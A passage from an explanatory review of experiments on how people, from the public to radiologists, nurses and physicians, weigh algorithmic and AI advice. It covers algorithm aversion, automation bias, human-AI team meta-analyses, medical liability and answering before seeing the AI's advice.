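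Fifteen forecasts give participants little experience with a model, however. A loan officer who works with one for years has many more chances to learn that it predicts better than they do, but only if someone tracks how accurate both are. Participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten rounds at once, and few workplaces impose such an all-or-nothing choice.

### A little control

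In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) made the choice less all-or-nothing by letting some participants alter a model's forecasts if they chose to use it. The researchers told participants that the model, which predicted pupils' percentiles on a maths test, was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between its forecasts and their own.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
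|---|---|
| **First study (288 people in a laboratory)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| **Second study (816 people online)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised use of the model almost as much as letting them adjust by up to 10, though 2 percentiles is very little when a forecast is typically off by 17.5. People didn't use all the freedom they had. Those allowed up to 10 percentiles moved forecasts by 5 on average, and those allowed up to 2 moved them by 1.3.

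Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who couldn't, probably because more of them used the model, not because they adjusted the forecasts well. People who relied on the model rarely made very large errors. In a third study, with 818 people, those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again. Limiting the size of the adjustments led to better forecasts in the next round.

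This remedy is easy to apply to forecasts on a scale, but harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions. A judge choosing between a signature bond and cash bail can't adjust the recommendation slightly, only accept or override it. Another concern is that someone who can move a forecast by two percentiles may feel in charge of it, and may take the blame for it, even though the model in effect determines it.

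### Giving an algorithm extra weight

Logg and colleagues wanted to separate distrust of algorithms from a general tendency to neglect advice. They gave everybody the same advice and changed only whether they attributed it to people or to an algorithm. Both attributions were true because the advice was always an average of earlier participants' guesses.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
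|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in the pop chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave more weight to the "algorithm" every time, even when judging romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight. People actually gave it 11 or 12 points more.

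Participants may have given the algorithm's number extra weight because they made a sensible guess about what the label meant. In the song and dating tasks, they learned only that "an algorithm" had produced the number, and they could reasonably have imagined one with more data behind it than a few hundred amateurs.

People can also show algorithm appreciation and still rely on the algorithm too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, the human advice came from one random participant and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 participants. The ideal weights were 0.5 for the person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's, but people gave them 0.24 and 0.34. They therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by about 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the person's.

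Expertise seems to change how people use advice, so findings from the public may not apply to professionals. Logg and colleagues gave four questions, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber sanctions, to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison is weak evidence, however, because it rests on only three forecasts.

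### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

These two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never found out how well the algorithm had done. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiments, people showed aversion to the model after watching it make mistakes, while control groups who had seen no mistakes preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

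People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement they would otherwise use. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgement.

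The two measures can classify the same person differently. Someone who moves their estimate 45% of the way towards an algorithm's, but only 30% of the way towards another person's, shows algorithm appreciation. If they had to bet entirely on either the algorithm's estimate or their own, they might well choose their own, which would count as algorithm aversion.

Algorithm aversion also depends on the size of the mistakes. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later working paper on choices between AI and human forecasters, reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI's stated past error became smaller or the human forecaster's stated error became larger. So people respond to evidence about accuracy, even if they demand a wide margin before they switch.

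Many high-stakes decisions concern things nobody can predict well. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and proposed a reason people resist even the best available algorithm in such cases. They found that people have *diminishing sensitivity* to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and a slight miss bothers people more than an equal difference between a bad miss and a slightly worse one.

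As a made-up example, suppose a person's annoyance at a forecast is the square root of its error. An algorithm that always misses by 4 causes an annoyance of 2. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average annoyance of only 1.5, so the person prefers the human. If the task were predictable enough for the algorithm to miss by only 1 each time, the annoyance it causes would fall to 1 and the person would choose the algorithm.

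People choose the human forecaster for a chance of near perfection. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes this research as showing that they will accept more very bad forecasts if very good ones are also more likely. In another of the experiments, people stuck with human forecasts even though they believed that the algorithm would beat them, after learning that it usually missed their performance goal. In an article from Chicago Booth, Dietvorst attributes this to people asking whether the algorithm meets their target when they should ask whether it would do better than they would.

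The gamble can be reasonable when only near-exact answers are worth anything, because the best forecaster is then the one who gives the most of them, whatever their average error. But this doesn't justify the choice of the participants who predicted business-school results, because using the model earned more even though their bonus rewarded only near-exact answers.

### When the stakes sound higher

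Experimenters can't ethically let members of the public make real life-or-death decisions, so they simulate these decisions. Participants in the business-school study could win at most $10 for accuracy, and Logg and colleagues mostly offered raffle tickets.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people in charge of an imaginary armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

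The robot's opinions were random, but participants didn't know this and never learned whether their answers were right. They kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed and changed it 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their answers were right.

Those figures suggest that out of 100 disagreements, about 72 first answers would have been right and 28 wrong. To end up with 54 right after changing 58 answers, participants must have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. So they gave up roughly half of their right answers and 70% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were mistaken, and Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who gave way had been less confident to begin with. But they still changed far too many answers, because a random adviser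 provides no information and each change was more likely to introduce an error than correct one.

Whether this was overtrust is debatable. The experimenters introduced the robot as a partner, and it said that it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes. Someone who was barely more than 50% sure of their own memory, and who assumed that the robot was right nine times in ten, would have been sensible to switch. Participants assumed this without any record of the robot's performance, much as people in the business-school study were more willing to bet on a model that they hadn't yet seen fail. A robot that visibly made mistakes might have quickly lost its influence.

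Participants deferred to the robot just as much when it appeared on a screen as when it stood in the room, but those who thought it more intelligent deferred more. In a second experiment, the most human-like robot was only modestly more persuasive than the least human-like one. All participants faced the same scenario, so neither experiment can establish whether high stakes make people more or less deferential. But the results do count against the idea that people will automatically think for themselves when lives seem to depend on it. Participants did hesitate to kill, as those who had first identified a target as a civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an enemy.

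People may treat a machine's moral advice differently from its factual advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong, and some valued its information but rejected its moral reasoning. None described following it blindly. This fits the distinction between prediction and judgement, but the evidence is participants' written accounts of their reasons, and few people would write that they had followed a computer blindly. Holbrook and colleagues, by contrast, measured what people did.

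The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied national security decisions in a much larger sample. For their 2024 paper *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they ran a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, in some cases with a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign knowledge, and people who know a little about AI may differ from others in many ways, so the results do not show that a short training course is worse than none.

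No participant in these simulations had to defend a decision to a commander, a court or a bereaved family. That kind of accountability might make people check the evidence more carefully, or it might make them follow the algorithm because "the system recommended it" is an easy defence.

### Results across many experiments

Reliance matters mainly because it affects performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and online workers.

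People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This loss is small by the usual conventions. The comparison is also slightly unfair to people with AI, because the better performer is chosen after the scores are known and is therefore more likely to have been lucky.

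The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which people classified birds and spotted fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
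|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible for the bird task. On the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing which advice to reject. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, which helps when the person is better at the task than the algorithm and hurts otherwise.

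If this pattern holds, a person and an AI that together outperform either one alone can do worse than the AI alone once the AI improves. The pair's score may still rise, but accuracy will be a weaker reason for people to keep the final say.

Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, which supplied about 85% of the results, showed an average loss of 0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could have been due to chance. Adding explanations or showing the AI's confidence made no reliable difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular hospital or court.

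*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, examines generative AI, which includes chatbots. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This loss is larger than the one found in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

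This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, and combinations in which people and AI did different parts of the work performed better. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is a concern because the field relies heavily on them. None of these patterns establishes a cause, because experiments that included explanations may also have differed in other ways.

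AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the new analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. The results agree closely with those of their earlier, manual analysis, which gives more confidence in the general pattern than in the exact estimates.

### Conversations with chatbots

In most of the experiments described so far, everyone received advice in a fixed form. A chatbot's advice depends on what the person tells it, so even a good chatbot can give poor advice to someone who leaves out an important symptom.

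*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

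Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Conversations went wrong partly because people gave the models incomplete information and sometimes did not use a correct suggestion.

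All three models were old by the time the trial was published, and a newer one might ask better questions. Participants were also acting out someone else's illness from a written description. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. But the trial exposes a weakness in measures such as weight on advice, which cover only what people do after they receive advice and not whether they manage to obtain good advice.

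Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied people's tendency to accept a chatbot's answers too easily. Their 2026 paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to others.

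In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher with the chatbot than without it when the chatbot's answer was right, and about 15 points lower when its answer was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was often wrong. Careful participants could have caught many of the errors in these puzzles with a little arithmetic, but someone facing a bail decision or an ambiguous scan cannot check an answer that way.

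The second experiment added a time limit, which made people working alone do worse. A correct chatbot made up for some of that loss, but a wrong one still lowered accuracy. In the third, participants earned money for each right answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. This improved their performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still misled them.

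## Experiments with doctors, nurses and other professionals

Professionals know their subject, so they should be better at judging an algorithm's advice than the volunteers in most laboratory experiments. They also often have information the algorithm lacks, such as a patient's history. Experiments on realistic cases with known answers suggest that these advantages are real but don't reliably lead to better decisions. Many professionals combine advice poorly with what they already know, and bad advice can mislead them too.

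### Radiologists and chest X-rays

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

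The experiment varied two kinds of extra information. One was the output of CheXpert, an algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gave a probability for each abnormality. The other was the patient's history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so the history was private information in the sense used here. The history can greatly affect the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung might be pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

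Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with one kind of extra information, and with both kinds. Most saw different patients in each condition. A group of 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier readings. Another 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it. These repeated readings let Agarwal and colleagues see how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed.

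Most of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

The algorithm CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to CheXpert's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%. The radiologists' estimates could also have improved CheXpert's, since an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

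The average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with CheXpert when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. The radiologists must have been misinterpreting the predictions, because someone who understood them perfectly could have ignored the unhelpful ones and would not have done worse in any of these groups of cases.

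### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistakes with an equation for how a radiologist updates their estimate. Let $q$ be the radiologist's probability without the algorithm and $p$ their probability with it. Let $L$ be the likelihood ratio of the algorithm's prediction. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An ideal radiologist would have $b = d = 1$, and would calculate $L$ among patients whose X-rays looked the same to them. In the best-fitting version, $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence far less weight than their own. They also calculated $L$ without accounting for what they had already seen. They therefore treated CheXpert's prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray, which is the double counting that the sepsis nurse had to avoid with mottled skin.

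Double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50% while the algorithm predicts 30%. Suppose also that, among X-rays this radiologist rates at 50%, the algorithm predicts 30% twice as often when the abnormality is absent as when it is present. The radiologist should then lower the estimate to 33%. But a radiologist who takes 30% as evidence for the abnormality, because it is twice the usual rate, and gives the algorithm full weight will raise the estimate to 71%. With the weight of 0.26, the estimate rises only to 56%.

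In this example, giving the algorithm too little weight limits the error from double counting. Advice to "trust the AI more" would make the radiologist's estimate worse unless they also learned how the algorithm's evidence overlaps with theirs.

To see whether double counting explained the results, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what it would do to the estimate:

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the prediction |
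|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the estimate the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the estimate the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1, and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment. Weighted by their shares, the three changes average out to almost zero. Underweighting alone could not produce this pattern, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate. The explanation is persuasive but less certain than the finding of no average benefit, because Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything their reading of the image had in common with CheXpert's.

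About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the algorithm, and Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for what distinguished them. He used the same data but measured accuracy as yes-or-no agreement with the panel on 15 findings, including rare ones. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61%, so the algorithm removed about one error in twenty. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more.

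The second pattern makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the algorithm. But each effect is only about half a percentage point for a typical difference between radiologists, and the link with confidence weakens in some subsets of the data. Hospitals couldn't use that link to choose which radiologists should have the algorithm.

### Which cases to give to whom

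If radiologists misuse the predictions, a hospital might do better to withhold some of them. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to assign cases of suspected airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Depending on CheXpert's prediction, each case could go to the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. Seeing the prediction did not make radiologists faster, so their time cost about $10 per patient either way. Their treatment decisions implied that a typical radiologist thought a false alarm half as bad as a missed case, which means treating a patient when the probability of an opacity is above one third.

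The best assignment depends on the cost of a missed case. If that cost is below about $100, the algorithm should decide nearly every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. Even when a missed case is extremely costly, radiologists should read only 51% of patients' scans, most of them without the algorithm's help. Compared with having a radiologist read every scan unaided, the most accurate of these assignments reduces errors and saves about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient.

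Dividing cases between radiologists and AI can therefore work even when showing radiologists the AI's predictions does not help. But the radiologists had received only instructions and 50 example cases. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, so better training might change this conclusion.

The calculation also treats one abnormality at a time. An X-ray can show several, and it would be impractical for a hospital to let the algorithm decide about a patient's lungs while a radiologist looks only at the heart. Like learning to defer, the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the cases they received the same way they had read them in the full mix of cases.

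### Nurses and deteriorating patients

Radiologists usually have time to look again, but a nurse watching several patients may have to decide quickly who needs help. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe their experiment on this kind of decision. Participants reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

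A good rating meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Compared with working unaided, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern 3 points higher, on average, for emergencies than for other patients. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% decline would close it. After a 120% decline, she would rate her concern 0.6 points higher for the other patients than for the emergencies.

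The harm from the worst predictions was nearly twice the benefit from the best, but an average could easily hide this. In a simplified example, suppose an AI gives its best kind of prediction in 90% of cases and its worst kind in 10%. Using the middle of each range, participants would do about 43% better overall. Yet in the 10% of cases with the worst predictions, they would still be unable to tell who was in danger.

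Some of the misleading predictions concerned patients whom participants could easily assess without help. Participants could see the evidence themselves, and in some conditions the AI's notes pointed to data that contradicted its prediction. According to Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and overwhelmed any effect the notes had. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants saw the patient, and that participants did not consciously hand over the decision.

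However, the experiment is poor evidence about experienced nurses, because 450 of the 462 participants were nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and only 12 were licensed nurses. It shows that people with some clinical training can lose an ability they have when working alone, but 12 nurses are too few to show whether years of experience on a ward would prevent this loss.

### Doctors and language models

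Language models raise the same problem in another form, because they give reasons for their advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran an early randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases. All of them had their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. GPT-4 alone, with prompts written by the researchers, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

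The physicians therefore gained little from a model that could outperform them. Part of the reason may have been how they used it, as with the members of the public who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. The researchers gave the model the whole case in a carefully designed prompt, while a physician might ask one narrow question. In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases about how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without, and roughly as well as GPT-4 alone. So doctors can benefit from a language model, but neither trial showed doctors with GPT-4 outperforming GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

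Neither trial was designed to test how doctors respond to wrong advice. Orson Xu and colleagues tested this in an experiment on skin conditions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, reports that nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its diagnoses in plain language. With these explanations, the public's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students were swayed by wrong advice more than the physicians were.

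This is some of the better evidence that expertise protects people. Xu's explanation is that experienced doctors can test an argument against what they know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. Medical students have studied much of the same material, so practice seems to add protection beyond what study provides.

The protection was weaker when physicians saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own. They deferred to it more, especially if it came with an explanation. A doctor who first reads the AI's case for psoriasis may look at the rash for signs of psoriasis, while one who has already settled on eczema will notice that the two diagnoses differ and can ask why.

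*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or illness. When the researchers had deliberately steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made that choice 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

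The gap between 2.0% and 49.4% combines the harm from bad advice with any help from good advice, so it overstates the harm if some physicians would have erred unaided. Deliberately harmful advice may also be harder to resist than an ordinary mistake, because someone has chosen the wrong answer and built a case for it. That could partly explain why these physicians did so much worse than Xu's, whose AI made mistakes in diagnosing skin conditions. Even so, the result suggests that a medical licence is not enough to make someone a reliable check on an AI.

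### Learning from what happens to patients

A doctor who accepts bad advice might still discover the problem by watching how patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, who said they worked as doctors.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups the recovery rate was 70% with the drug and 20% without it.

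Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. Members of the public had shown the same pattern in an earlier version of the task.

The physicians' own decisions made the mistake harder to notice. At those rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The labels would seem right, although the second group would do worse only because fewer of them received the drug. The physicians also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Their rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% who recovered with the drug,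 as if they had forgotten to subtract the patients who would have recovered without it.

Sixty patients is a small sample. A physician who treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other could easily see recovery rates 10 or 15 percentage points apart by chance, so one who started out trusting the labels would have had only modest evidence against them by the end. The physicians couldn't draw on medical knowledge either, because the disease was fictitious and they knew nothing about the patients except their labels. The experiment therefore tests whether doctors learn well from outcomes, not whether they would spot a label that conflicted with a patient's symptoms.

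In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. The other 118 physicians again generally trusted the labels, and they also failed to realise that the drug was useless. They could have found out by leaving more patients untreated and comparing them with the rest, but a doctor with a supposedly promising drug may be reluctant to do that. Outside the laboratory, doctors learn outcomes months later, if at all, and for different patients with different illnesses, so they will probably be even slower to correct an AI's errors through experience.

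### How liability changes the choice

The experiments so far leave out a practising doctor's risk of being sued, which may depend on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had overruled an AI that turned out to be correct. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice.

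Malpractice research with mock juries, reported by Axios in November 2026, also suggests that physicians who reject an AI's recommendation could face a higher risk of losing in court, according to Das's summary in *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*. This research may overlap with the *Nature Health* experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The threshold formula shows how this can change a decision. Suppose, as before, that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so a radiologist should act on any probability above 10%. The AI flags a scan, and the radiologist, after taking the flag into account, thinks there is a 7% chance that something is wrong. On medical grounds, they should overrule the AI. But if they fear that a missed case will be twice as bad for them because the AI had flagged it, the threshold falls to $1/(18+1)$,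 or about 5%, and they will follow the AI and order more tests, even though their estimate is still 7%.

Radiologists are under more pressure to accept an AI's warning than to overrule it. Overruling a false alarm spares a patient an unnecessary biopsy but earns the radiologist no credit, while overruling a correct warning leaves a written record that the AI flagged the problem and the radiologist dismissed it. If jurors behave like those in the experiment, the law will encourage radiologists to rely too much on an AI's warnings, even when they know that many of them are false.

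Reading the scan a second time seems to give radiologists some legal protection, perhaps because jurors take it as a sign of care. It might also improve the decision if the radiologist does the first reading before seeing the AI's result. But the second reading takes up time that the AI was supposed to save, and 53% of jurors still sided against the radiologist.

Liability also complicates Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to have radiologists read some scans without the algorithm's prediction. If a radiologist then missed a cancer, the hospital might have to explain to a jury why it withheld the prediction, and that could be hard to defend even if the proposal were better for patients on average.

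Mock jurors know that their verdict has no real consequences, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. Jurors' views may matter mainly because they influence what doctors, hospitals and insurers expect a jury to do. A radiologist who has read about these experiments might start to defer to the algorithm before any court has decided such a case.

### From written cases to a working day

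Written cases, or vignettes, let researchers give many professionals the same problem. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave imaginary cases of urinary tract infection to 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The physicians made decisions before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. A trial with real patients on that scale would be slow and expensive, and researchers could not ethically introduce errors into it on purpose.

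But these experiments don't reproduce most of the conditions of a normal working day. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had no time limit and weren't interrupted by calls about other patients. Their accuracy was similar to that of the radiologists who had originally read the scans at Stanford, which suggests that they took the task seriously, but it doesn't show how they would use an algorithm at the end of a night shift. A tired radiologist might accept its predictions without much thought, or might gain more from them because their own reading had become less accurate.

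Researchers who study bad advice also need enough of it to measure its effects, so their experiments may include far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In practice, a nurse might see hundreds of good predictions before a dangerous one. By then she would have learned to trust the AI and might be less likely to catch the mistake. But she might also have used it long enough to know which kinds of patients it gets wrong, something she could not learn from ten cases in an experiment.

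Vignettes usually stop at the first decision. A doctor with a real patient can order another test, ask a colleague or have the patient come back. These steps catch some errors, so a wrong answer to a vignette doesn't necessarily mean a real patient would be harmed. They can also fail, particularly if an AI's confident advice has convinced everyone that no follow-up is needed. Only studies of real patients can measure how often these steps catch errors and how often they fail. Mammography screening trials, for example, count the cancers that appear after a scan was declared clear.

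## Experiments that change how the work is divided

Physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment deferred less to the same AI when they made their own diagnosis before seeing its answer. A hospital can change this timing by swapping the order of two screens, which is far easier than retraining its staff or building a better model. Researchers have tried this and several other changes without altering the algorithm.

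### Judging before seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials in public agencies typically see the system's assessment first and then confirm or modify it, so they never have to state a view of their own. The worry is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from the first figure one sees.

In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI assessed the first two correctly and got the third backwards. About half the participants saw each assessment before giving their own judgement, and the rest saw it afterwards. In this and a second experiment, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging. The testimony clearly pointed one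 way, so people had good grounds for rejecting the wrong assessment. They wouldn't always have such grounds in a real case.

Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that also support judging before seeing the algorithm's answer. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less, though it still influenced them. Researchers call such a step *cognitive forcing* because having to commit to an answer makes people think the problem through.

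Making people more sceptical of wrong advice could also make them reject correct advice, which is far more common in a decent system. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*. Their participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard does with a passport. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could make mistakes but not how often.

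In one of the experiments, 86 people worked without advice on some pairs, with advice from the start on others, and on the rest saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. Kokje and colleagues' percentages for this last arrangement imply the following results per 1,000 pairs:

| | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agrees with the AI, so no advice appears | 827 right | 19 wrong |
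| First answer conflicts, person switches | 58 right | 9 wrong |
| First answer conflicts, person keeps it | 40 wrong | 47 right |

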